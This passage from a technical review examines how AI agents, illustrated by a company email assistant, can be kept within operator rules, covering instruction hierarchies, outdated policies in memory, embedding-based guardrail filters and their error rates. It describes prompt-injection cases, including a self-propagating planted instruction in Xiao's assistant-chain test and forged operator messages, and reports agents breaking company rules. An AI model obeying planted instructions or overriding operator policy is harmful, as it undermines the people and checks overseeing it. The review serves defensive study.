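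Shorter contexts help in some cases. In Gamage's experiment, adding 20 tool descriptions (about 10,000 tokens) lowered Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 60% to 10%, and Mistral's from 73% to 50%. By turn 25, Mistral's compliance was 20% with or without them. In two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length caused much less harm than descriptions of realistic cloud-computing tools. Operators therefore have reason to remove tools the agent doesn't need, especially those related to its work.

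Training can improve a model's general ability to follow rules. According to Kutomanov's review, reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting every criterion raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, a test with up to 20 criteria per conversation. This training is mostly left to developers, since few companies will train a model just to make it follow an email policy. But an operator can choose among models, and the gap between GLM 5.3 and gpt-oss-120b on the same office tasks was far larger than the gain from any of these techniques.

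Two simple changes also reduced violations of document rules in the office scenarios. Removing the push to finish lowered the average violation rate from 43.6% to 32.2%, though the agents would presumably also leave more legitimate work undone. Stating the rule and the items it covered in the instruction lowered the rate from 32.2% to 4.7%. In the running example, the harness could add a sentence to the employee's request saying that Dana works for an outside company, so the rule forbids sending her the price list. But the harness would first have to determine that Northfield is an outside company, and software that can determine this could also block the email.

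## Who may issue a rule, and whether it is still in force

A model that reliably follows rules can still follow the wrong one. Its context may contain the email rule along with an employee's message asking for an exception, a customer's web page that claims one, and a saved note from a month when the company had suspended the rule. All of these reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. Embedding search may have selected some of them because they were close in meaning to the current request, but closeness doesn't show who wrote a text or whether a later text has replaced it. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, which often works but not always. To determine whether a rule is still in force, somebody has to keep records outside the model.

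### Ranking instructions by their source

The harness divides a chat model's input into messages and labels each one with a role marker, which shows whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool. Providers reserve these markers, so users normally can't type them. But the model processes the text after a marker in the same way as any other text, and it gives the operator's words priority only because it was trained to.

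Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. They then used examples to train a model to follow both a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked instruction when the two were compatible, and to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent when they conflicted.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, turns this ranking into a chain of command. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, links to the edition of 18 December 2025 and lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. A small set of hard rules at the root and system levels binds both operators and users.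 Most other policies are defaults, so a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a comic insult. The employer's email ban is a developer-level instruction and should prevail over an employee's request.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, summarises two further rules. Models should ignore instructions in untrusted data by default. When instructions at the same level conflict, an explicit one takes precedence over an implicit one, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, the later one takes precedence.

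Both rules cause difficulties for a policy store. Retrieved passages usually arrive as tool output, so a model that applied the first rule strictly would give the company's policy no more authority than an outsider's email. This may partly explain why agents in Lee and colleagues' office scenarios broke rules from internal documents much more often than rules the user had stated. The operator can write in the system prompt that passages from the policy store carry the operator's authority, but then so does anything that somebody manages to add to the store. The second rule concerns the order of messages in a conversation, but when two policies arrive in the same batch of search results, their order usually reflects similarity scores rather than their dates.

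### How often models respect the ranking

*Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of conflicting constraints and used the separation between system and user messages to show which had priority. Most models followed the higher-ranked constraint in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, although they did much better when given a single constraint. A model choosing at random would have followed the higher-ranked constraint half the time. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o averaged 40.8%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 45.8%.

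Explaining the ranking to the model brought no noticeable improvement when *IHEval* (2025) tested it. The test added a note to the prompt that put system messages first, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs, and told the model to resolve conflicts in that order. With or without the note, GPT-4o scored above 90% on the safety tests but below 65% on those involving tools, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged less than 20% overall. Safety training probably helped GPT-4o on the safety tests, but a soft rule such as the email ban gets no such help.

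*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which proposes further training for this ability, tests models with weak and strong wording on both sides of the conflict. It also counts refusals and hybrid answers separately. The separate count matters for agents because an assistant that cites the email rule but still attaches the price list has partly complied with both instructions.

The models in the two 2025 tests are now old, and newer ones seem to handle simple conflicts better. The models in Chen's main experiment, for example, followed every rule they could see. But forged operator messages still defeated some re-inserted rules, and planted text was a major source of violations in Sadon and colleagues' tests. The remaining weakness seems to be more in recognising who is speaking than in choosing between a known operator and a known user.

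### Prompt injection as a problem of authority

Prompt injection succeeds when a model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. A database program can avoid the equivalent problem by receiving commands and data through separate inputs, so it never executes the data. A language model receives both through one input. A role marker can label a customer's document as a tool result, but an instruction planted in that document has the same label as the prices and addresses around it.

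The model can't ignore every instruction in a document. If an employee writes, "Follow the steps in the attached checklist," those steps have authority because the employee delegated it. Another document in the same folder may also contain commands but have no authority. To tell them apart, the model has to work out what the employee meant to delegate, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder.

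Trust also depends on purpose, as *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out in its survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. A weather service may report a temperature but may not issue a lasting instruction, and a colleague may edit a shared document but may not extend another user's permissions. A single marker for tool output can't express these limits.

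Memory prolongs the problem. If the assistant saves a planted instruction as a note, the note can affect its actions weeks later. By then the original document is no longer in the context and the note looks like part of the assistant's own records, so filtering the current prompt for suspicious documents would not remove it.

An assistant's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorses a warning by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security, and so relax their precautions. An operator whose assistant has never obeyed a planted instruction may not have faced a capable attacker.

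### An old policy that matches better

When the operator's own texts disagree, knowing who wrote them is not enough to decide which one applies. Suppose an employee in the London office asks the assistant on 7 October 2026 to send a contract to the company's outside counsel. The policy store contains four relevant passages, shown here with invented similarity scores.

| Passage | Score | Issuer | In force | Scope |
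|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff may send contracts to outside counsel." | 0.91 | Legal department | 1 March 2022 to 31 May 2026 | All offices |
| "No need to ask before sending contracts to counsel this year." | 0.86 | A sales manager | From 10 July 2026 | Not stated |
| "German staff may send contracts to counsel on the approved list." | 0.83 | Legal department | From 1 August 2026 | Germany |
| "External disclosure of signed agreements requires the general counsel's approval." | 0.71 | Legal department | From 1 June 2026 | All offices |

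The 2022 policy ranks first because it uses the employee's own words. The policy that replaced it uses the words "disclosure" and "agreements" instead and ranks last, so a search that returns three passages leaves out the only one that applies. Returning all four would help only if the model could tell which one applies, and it can't tell that from the quoted sentences alone.

Software can use the last three columns to settle the question before the model sees anything. It can exclude the 2022 policy by its dates, the sales manager's message by its issuer, and the German rule by its scope, which leaves only the approval requirement. Sorting by date alone would have put the German rule first. The filter must compare each policy's dates with the date of the action rather than choose the newest policy, because the 2022 policy would still have applied if the employee had asked on 20 May 2026.

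A version field links each policy to its replacement. A search that finds the 2022 text can then follow the link to the 2026 text, however low the newer text scores. This helps because a replacement often uses different words from the text it replaces. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a search for a software vulnerability found the notice announcing it, but the release note for the version that fixed it ranked 420th in a store of 2,300 documents. The system therefore answered that nobody had fixed the vulnerability.

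A new document can also replace only part of an older one. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes construction documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 that all match a question about the concrete for a station. The correct answer is Grade 40, but retaining walls not attached to the station may remain at Grade 30. A flag that retired an entire earlier document could remove clauses that still apply. Users sometimes ask about an older version. In *VersionRAG* (2025), a developer asks about version 15.14.0 of a programming tool, and an ordinary search mixes in passages from versions 14 and 16.

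*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system that records each document's issuer, number, dates, replacement and scope in separate fields. The system splits documents by article so that a chunk does not combine clauses with different effective dates. A simpler method, which works with any search service, is to add a line such as "superseded by X" to the passage. But the replacement isn't known when the old policy is first stored, so somebody has to add the line later. Even then, the software doesn't exclude the passage, so this method relies on the model to take the line into account.

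### Experiments with outdated memories

*HoH* (2025) found that retrieving only outdated passages posed a greater risk to a model's answers than retrieving nothing relevant.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store kept each version as a separate statement, and the question asked for the current one. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new statements named the same person and matched the question about equally well. The table shows how two repairs affected the search and the answers of two models that read the top five results.

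| Method | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5-14B correct, no dates | GLM-4.6 correct, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B correct, years shown | GLM-4.6 correct, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Newer of the top two results moved to first place | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| New version overwrites the old | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

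Putting the newer result first doubled the search score but made Qwen's answers worse, because the context still included the old version. In a cleaner comparison, two stores returned the same statement first for every question. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with one store and 32.7% with the other, which also returned old versions. Showing the year of each statement almost eliminated the difference between methods and adds very little overhead. An operator who can't build a filter should at least give the model the effective dates.

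In the main test, facts arrived in order and the newest was correct by design. The test included no cases like the German rule or the sales manager's message, where the year alone would mislead the model.

New information can make an earlier fact outdated without mentioning it. Suppose the company's email rule exempts firms in which the company holds a majority stake, and the company sells its stake in Northfield. The exemption no longer covers Northfield, but the announcement of the sale does not mention email. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday cases of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop suggesting the bicycle. The models had both conversations in their context, within histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

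The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 15.7%. On direct questions, Gemini identified the outdated fact in 92% of cases where the new statement concerned the same attribute as the old one, such as the user's home city. When the question was worded as if the outdated fact were still true, Gemini corrected it in only 30% of cases. An employee makes this second kind of request by writing, "Since Northfield is one of ours, send Dana the price list."

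Retrieving the new information didn't solve the problem, a result Chao and colleagues summarise as "visibility does not imply authority". LightMem, a memory system they examined closely, retrieved the relevant update for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but still failed on 99% of the questions where it had retrieved the update.

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) made the dependencies between facts explicit. For example, a user might say that a new diagnosis would mean a change of medication, and later report the diagnosis. Six memory systems averaged 3% accuracy at inferring the new value, and 1% at recognising that an old value had become uncertain when no rule supplied a replacement. With the entire conversation of about 35,000 tokens in its context, GPT-4.1 mini scored 3% and 4% on these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% and 35%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91%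 across the whole benchmark when it received only the relevant facts, so the tasks were solvable. A system in which Opus 4.7 maintained the notes closed part of the gap, at about 70 times the baseline cost.

### Why more context does not settle authority

Ding and colleagues cite both benchmarks in a broader argument about persistent memory. They argue that a larger window or better search helps a system find what it recorded, but doesn't determine which records should persist, which of two conflicting records has authority, how new evidence should change a record, or how a user can revoke one. Brief HQ, which sells a store designed to solve the problem, makes a similar case in *The context window is not the bottleneck. Relevance is*. The company concedes that an ordinary search index would also work if it kept reliable records of status and authorship.

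The experiments with whole conversations support the claim that a text can be in the context window without governing the answer. But in Murshed's test, models that were given every version of a fact answered about 95% of questions correctly once they were also given the years. A context window can include information about validity if somebody has recorded it, so the missing records are a larger obstacle than the window.

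A small pilot by Ding and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested several memory systems on nine sequences of events, including withdrawn permissions, deletion requests, conflicting edits and planted instructions, and checked 15 obligations. Three systems used the same Qwen model and differed in whether they gave it the latest events, the most similar events, or all events. Each met 7 of the 15 obligations. They usually identified what had been deleted, but failed to report the current state of permissions or to block tasks that relied on old ones. Two systems that stored only extracted facts met 4 and 3, because extraction had removed details about permissions and sources.

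A reference program that directly applied the protocol's rules met all 15 obligations. Ding and colleagues wrote both the rules and the program, so its score shows only that the obligations were achievable. Several obligations also required records that the other systems were not designed to keep. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot did not test whether adding those records would have closed the gap. The largest model in the main comparisons had eight billion parameters.

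Recovery has had the least attention. If a false exemption has been in the assistant's memory for a month, the company must delete it, find any summaries based on it, and identify the emails the assistant sent because of it, since deleting the exemption doesn't undo those emails. Ding and colleagues found some method for undoing changes in only 27 of the 435 works, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieval. The 27 is approximate, because when two coders checked 236 works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having such a method. But the gap between 27 and 269 is too large for that to matter.

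### What training, signatures and governed stores can fix

Developers can reply that hierarchy training keeps improving, and newer results support that reply for plain conflicts between operator and user. Better training would also help a model ignore planted instructions. But even a perfect ranking of sources would not help a model choose between the 2022 and 2026 policies, because the same legal department issued both. It also would not protect the operator from a message that the model mistakes for the operator's own.

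A separate channel addresses that second weakness. Only the operator's software can write to it, and the operator can sign each rule with a cryptographic key so that the harness can detect forgeries and alterations before it builds the context. Software has to check the signature because a model can't reliably verify one by reading it. Some of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey also bind each stored record to a verifiable account of its origin. They do this because a summary may combine an outsider's claim with the operator's rule and make both appear to come from the same source. A signature on the original rule doesn't cover the summary, so the harness must either preserve the signed wording or keep track of each passage's origin. Some designs also use this origin information to authorise tool calls.

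A valid signature shows who issued a rule and that nobody has altered it, but an expired rule can have one too. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that in memory systems, an operator's own revoked policy passes every provenance check. The system must also check whether a record is still current each time it reads it.

Governed stores are meant to mark old rules as invalid or remove them. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks whether older memories are still valid whenever new information arrives, rather than waiting until somebody asks. It raised GPT-4o mini's score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. But most requests to an email assistant mention neither the old fact nor the new one, and the model has to act on the current situation. On requests of that kind, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43% on the two types of conflict.

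Marking a record as invalid has no effect if the search does not use the mark. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a network, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. The search ranked the current version of a fact first for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed changed the search to prioritize valid facts, the figure rose to 83.3%.

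Removing old records carries the opposite risk of losing facts that should have been kept. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model edits or deletes stored facts as new ones arrive. When the smaller of two models made these decisions, the results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts, because the model had also deleted facts unrelated to the new information. A company may also need its old policies for audits and disputes, so marking them invalid is usually safer than deleting them.

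Every such store also needs a way to identify texts that concern the same matter. In Murshed's test, a simple method that matched full names ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used only short forms of the names, this fell to 16.9%. Company policies can have document numbers, which make matching much easier if whoever publishes the 2026 policy records which earlier one it replaces. The sales manager's message and the sale of a stake in Northfield have no such numbers. Somebody would have to notice that they affect the email rule and record the connection before the next request arrives.

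## Filters that decide by similarity

A rule in the context works only if the model follows it, so some operators add a filter to the harness. The filter scores each request or answer by its resemblance to known examples and blocks it if the score crosses a threshold. The block works whether or not the model follows the rule, but resemblance to forbidden material is only a rough guide to what the rule forbids. Embedding filters are fast and do well on collections of attack prompts. Their alerts become much less reliable when forbidden requests are rare, and they can't correctly apply a rule that depends on facts missing from the text.

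### Two ways to filter by embedding

The simpler design uses a store of bad examples. In the version that *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes, the operator collects known attack prompts, embeds them and stores the vectors. When a request arrives, the filter embeds it with the same model, compares it with the stored vectors, and flags it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The operator adjusts the threshold to keep the number of false alarms tolerable and adds new examples as they appear.

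Suppose the email assistant's filter stores the example "Email the price list to a customer" and blocks any request whose similarity to it scores above 0.80. The scores here are invented. "Send the autumn price list to Dana Reyes at Northfield" scores 0.84, so the filter blocks it. "Let Dana know what we'll be charging this autumn" scores 0.62 and passes, although it would disclose the same prices. "Am I allowed to email the price list to a customer?" scores 0.90, so the filter blocks an employee who is only asking about the rule.

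A filter can also block text that has too little in common with permitted material. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) rejects a question if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and rejects its own answer if the average is below 0.5. These thresholds keep the assistant on the subject of railways, which is easier than recognising a forbidden disclosure.

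The other design trains a small classifier on embeddings. A developer collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, embeds them all, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. In logistic regression, the estimated probability of harm is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

where *x* is the prompt's embedding, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The filter blocks the prompt if *p* reaches a threshold τ. Because the classifier also learns from harmless examples, it can give little weight to features that both groups share, such as the subject of prices.

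Some filters count overlapping words instead of comparing embeddings. They use scores such as BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both, and METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms. "Email the price list to the customer" and "Send the client our tariff" have almost no words in common, but an embedding model would probably place them close together. Error rates measured on one kind of filter therefore do not apply to the other.

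### Speed and accuracy on test prompts

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven small embedding classifiers on 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on another 4,568. With τ = 0.25, the best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts. On a widely available graphics processor, the embedding took about 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifier added about 2. For comparison, they cite 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a filter built on a full language model, though they took that figure from earlier work. Their filter also runs locally, so a company does not have to send its prompts to an outside service.

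The headline claim of 95.9% recall in 37.6 milliseconds combines the recall of the most accurate classifier with the time of the fastest, and that time leaves out some overheads. The most accurate classifier averaged 53 or 70 milliseconds, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. This hardly weakens the case for speed, since the fastest classifier's recall was 95.8%.

The false-alarm rate is harder to establish because the paper reports figures that it does not reconcile. Ahmed and colleagues report that logistic regression flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and that about 5% of the best classifier's alerts were wrong. But they also report that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, far below the threshold, which would mean there were no false alarms.

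The test data also make the result look stronger than it is. The 2,568 harmful test prompts came from collections not used to train the classifiers, but 1,600 of them were expanded from only 415 originals by paraphrasing and similar methods. The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from a single collection, AlpacaEval, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising that collection's style.

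In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much results can be inflated when training and test prompts come from the same collections. A classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.997 on new prompts from collections used in training. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. These classifiers used a language model's internal activations instead of text embeddings, so the size of the drop may differ for Reflex-Guard.

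### When forbidden requests are rare

About half of the prompts in these tests are harmful, but in an office the share may be tiny. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden, and a filter detects 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are forbidden and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 permitted requests. Only 95 of its 2,093 alerts, about 4.5%, are correct.

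In general, the share of alerts that are right, called precision, is

precision = *dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *π* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The same filter gives very different results as *π* changes.

| Share of requests that are forbidden | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% |
| 8% | 80.5% |
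| 1% | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

In the last row, catching every forbidden request would raise precision only to 4.8%, whereas reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates filters at thresholds that produce few false alarms, as well as by how well they rank prompts overall.

The threshold in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) shows how a balanced test can influence a filter's design. The method capped false alarms at 3% but also aimed to flag roughly half of all items. That target suited a test where half the items contained planted instructions, but it would make no sense in an ordinary office, where far fewer items would contain them.

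Nobody can look up the right value of *π* for a particular company. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy. Violations of a soft rule could be more common than attacks, because an employee can break the email rule with an innocent request. An operator would have to estimate *π* by checking a sample of its own traffic.

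A filter with a precision of 4.5% can still be useful. The requests it flags are 45 times as likely to be forbidden as the average request, and a reviewer would have to read 2,093 requests instead of 100,000. If a second, slower check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 130 alerts, 90 of them correct. The two checks together would miss about 10 of the 100 forbidden requests, compared with 5 for the first alone. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a similar second step, in which borderline cases go to a person or a language model. The false alarms are a much bigger problem if the filter blocks requests automatically, because it would stop 21 permitted requests for every forbidden one.

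### Similar wording, opposite meaning

Some products use embedding similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one such check, which raises an alert when the cosine similarity between the old and new wording falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, because the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

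Such a check would be poorly suited to confirming that compaction has preserved a company's rules, because its similarity scores were especially bad at identifying edits that weakened an obligation, such as changing "must" to "should".

The choice of embedding model matters. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models separated them with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. But real paraphrases usually share fewer words with the original than reversals do, and the existing check performed no better than chance with one of the better models in place. The evidence is limited, because Frias worked alone, used small sets of examples and tested only one deployed check.

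Better training data can help a classifier distinguish an attack from a harmless text on the same subject. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested classifiers that use a model's internal activations. Adding harmless counterparts of the attack conversations to the training data reduced false alarms on them from 57% to 22%. A 22% rate would still be too high for automatic blocking wherever such conversations are common.

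### A filter that confuses quotation with attack

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested the filter DonkeyRail in a setting where resemblance is both a sign of an attack and part of legitimate work. DonkeyRail is meant to catch planted instructions that copy themselves from one message to the next. It uses BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR to compare an email assistant's reply with the records the assistant has retrieved, so its error rates are not direct evidence about embedding filters.

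Each test used a chain of three assistants. One record given to the first assistant contained a planted instruction to add seven to the ticket number in the incoming email, print the result, and include the whole procedure in the reply. The next assistant received that reply as a record, along with a new ticket number. Xiao counted the first reply as passing on the instruction only if both later assistants added seven to their own ticket numbers rather than copying an earlier result.

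In 19 of 72 chains with the model gpt-6-luna, a reply carried the instruction onward. At its default threshold, the filter missed 8 of these 19 replies. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, most of them from tasks where the user had asked the assistant to quote a record or reuse it as a template. It flagged all 30 replies that completed such a task in full, but no ordinary acknowledgements. The other model, gpt-6.1-sol, never carried the instruction onward, yet the filter flagged 98 of its 192 legitimate replies.

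Xiao then raised the threshold until the filter flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. On new request templates and record formats, the filter still flagged 15 of gpt-6-luna's 192 legitimate replies and caught only 1 of the 19 harmful ones. Changing the threshold could not fix the filter because many legitimate replies had higher overlap scores than the harmful ones.

The filter's earlier test results did not reveal this. It had an AUC of 0.998 on its original test data, but the labels recorded whether a reply contained a fixed phrase, and none of the 19 harmful replies contained it. Xiao's figures are also limited because all the attacks used the same arithmetic task. Half of the legitimate tasks involved heavy copying, so 70 out of 192 is not an estimate of false alarms in ordinary email.

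An embedding filter might catch some of the reworded instructions that DonkeyRail missed. But if it compared replies with retrieved records in the same way, it would have the same trouble with quotations. A reply that is only an exact quotation has the same embedding as its source, so their cosine similarity is 1. Any threshold low enough to catch a paraphrased attack would also flag the quotation.

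### The same exchange under two policies

Xiao also makes an argument that applies to every kind of filter. Suppose a filter receives the task, the retrieved records and the proposed reply, and all three are identical in two situations, but the company's policy permits the reply in one and forbids it in the other. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input will be wrong in one of them. A filter that decides at random will be right half the time on average if the two situations are equally common.

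To illustrate this, Xiao built 64 pairs of cases about sharing contact details, where the two cases in each pair had identical text and differed only in policy. A filter given only the text got 64 of the 128 cases right, and a program that read the policy got all 128. The result follows from how Xiao built the cases, so it demonstrates the argument but does not measure how often the problem occurs.

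The argument applies fully to embedding filters because an embedding depends only on the embedded text. Identical texts get identical scores, no matter how many dimensions the vectors have or how well the developer trained the classifier. In the running example, the email to Dana may be word for word the same whether Northfield is a customer or an exempt company that the employer majority-owns, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

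The argument doesn't show that a filter must be wrong often. If 99% of otherwise identical emails are permitted, a filter that allows them all is right 99% of the time, although it misses every forbidden one. The argument applies when permission depends on something outside the text, such as the recipient's status, an approval, or the date a policy ended. Most of the company rules discussed so far depend on such facts. The argument doesn't apply when the text settles the matter, as with a ban on a particular phrase.

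Supplying the policy removes this obstacle in principle, because the filter's input now differs between the two situations. But an embedding filter may still be unable to use the policy. If the software embeds the policy and the exchange as one text, changing "may" to "may not" might move the vector very little, as the experiments on negation suggest.

Embedding them separately creates another problem for logistic regression. Suppose policy A permits contracts and forbids price lists, while policy B does the reverse. Before the final conversion to a probability, the classifier adds a policy score to an exchange score. The two permitted combinations then have the same total as the two forbidden ones:

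(*A* + contract) + (*B* + price list) = (*A* + price list) + (*B* + contract)

The two permitted combinations cannot both be below the threshold while the two forbidden ones are above it. Other classifiers, such as decision trees, can represent the interaction, but they would need training examples that cover many policies.

A language model acting as the filter can read the policy and the exchange together, but extra text can distort its verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding five retrieved documents changed about 14% of the filters' verdicts on harmless requests. Harmless Wikipedia articles tended to push verdicts towards "safe", including on harmful material. The operator should therefore give such a filter the applicable clause and the facts needed to apply it, which often come from records outside the conversation, rather than a set of search results.

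### Safety against usefulness

If a filter scores text in a fixed way, a stricter threshold catches at least as many forbidden texts but also raises at least as many false alarms. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of filter, including commercial services, small classifiers and general language models acting as judges. The table shows some of the filters' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and SAGE contains harmful ones. The times are averages from the attack tests.

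| Filter | PHTest (harmless) | SAGE (harmful) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.897 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.975 | 0.940 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.962 | 0.972 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.821 | 0.983 | 1.86 |

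Azure's perfect score on harmless prompts means little, because Azure also let nearly all of the SAGE prompts through. The two GPT-4o rows and the two Gemini rows show the trade-off most clearly. With more elaborate instructions, each model caught more harmful prompts but was slower and did worse on harmless ones.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in safety reduces usefulness or speed, but their results don't support so strict a rule. GPT-4o with simple instructions beat Llama Guard on both sets, so a better filter can reduce both kinds of error. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose product is in the comparison. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

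Newer filters have improved on part of this trade-off. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. IBM's Granite filter wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard, the filter that the paper introduces, flagged none. The percentages imply about 340 prompts in total, so LLaDA-Guard's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. At that rate, if 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden and the filter catches 95% of them, about nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

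A filter's accuracy also depends on whether its developers built it for the rule in question. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of planted instructions in a test of agents that use tools. Its false-alarm rates were 9% and 10%, respectively. Most general-purpose filters look for categories such as violence and fraud, which don't cover an email with a price list attached.

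### What the theory of computation rules out

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They assume that the language model can produce every finite string of text, and prove that such a filter then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a text is forbidden.

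If an algorithm can decide the policy, it can serve as the filter, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose a perfect filter exists. To decide whether a given text is forbidden, one can try prompts and random choices in order until the model produces that text, then use the filter's result. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, so the policy is decidable.

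If the policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. If a filter made only finitely many errors, adding a table of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. Rules about form, such as a list of banned phrases, are decidable, but a rule against any program that would ever take a harmful action is not. Deciding it would solve the halting problem, which is determining whether an arbitrary program eventually stops.

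The result is a reason to doubt any vendor who promises perfect filtering for every possible policy. Amer and colleagues recommend that requirements about the meaning or effect of text include a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary. But the theorem does not show that filters make many mistakes in practice, because the model may almost never produce the infinitely many texts they misjudge. For any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. It can do this by passing a long but finite list of permitted texts and blocking everything else. The proof that such a filter exists does not give a practical way to build it.

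Real systems also limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle as a table with a verdict for each output, although nobody could compile a table that large.

The filters tested above made errors for other reasons, namely rare violations, unsuitable training data and scores that measured the wrong thing. Missing facts are also a separate problem. The email rule is easy to compute once the software has the recipient's status, but even unlimited computing power would not reveal that status from the text alone. Amer and colleagues show that if software observes every action and can stop each one, it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, even where no filter could judge a program's text in advance.

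## Checking actions outside the model

A model can follow every rule in its context and still do something forbidden when the deciding fact is stored elsewhere. Suppose the finance director approved sending the Restricted price list to Northfield, but only until 30 September 2026. On 7 October, an employee pastes the approval into a request and leaves out the end date. The assistant has the rule and an approval in its context, so it sends the file. Training it to follow rules more strictly would not have helped. A program that looked up the approval before the assistant sent the email would have found that it had expired.

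### Violations the model has no way to see

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies failures of this kind. In one example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". HR had put the sheet there temporarily, and it contains pay guidance that only HR and management may read. The user means well, the file names look harmless, and the tools return no warning, so the assistant shares all three files.

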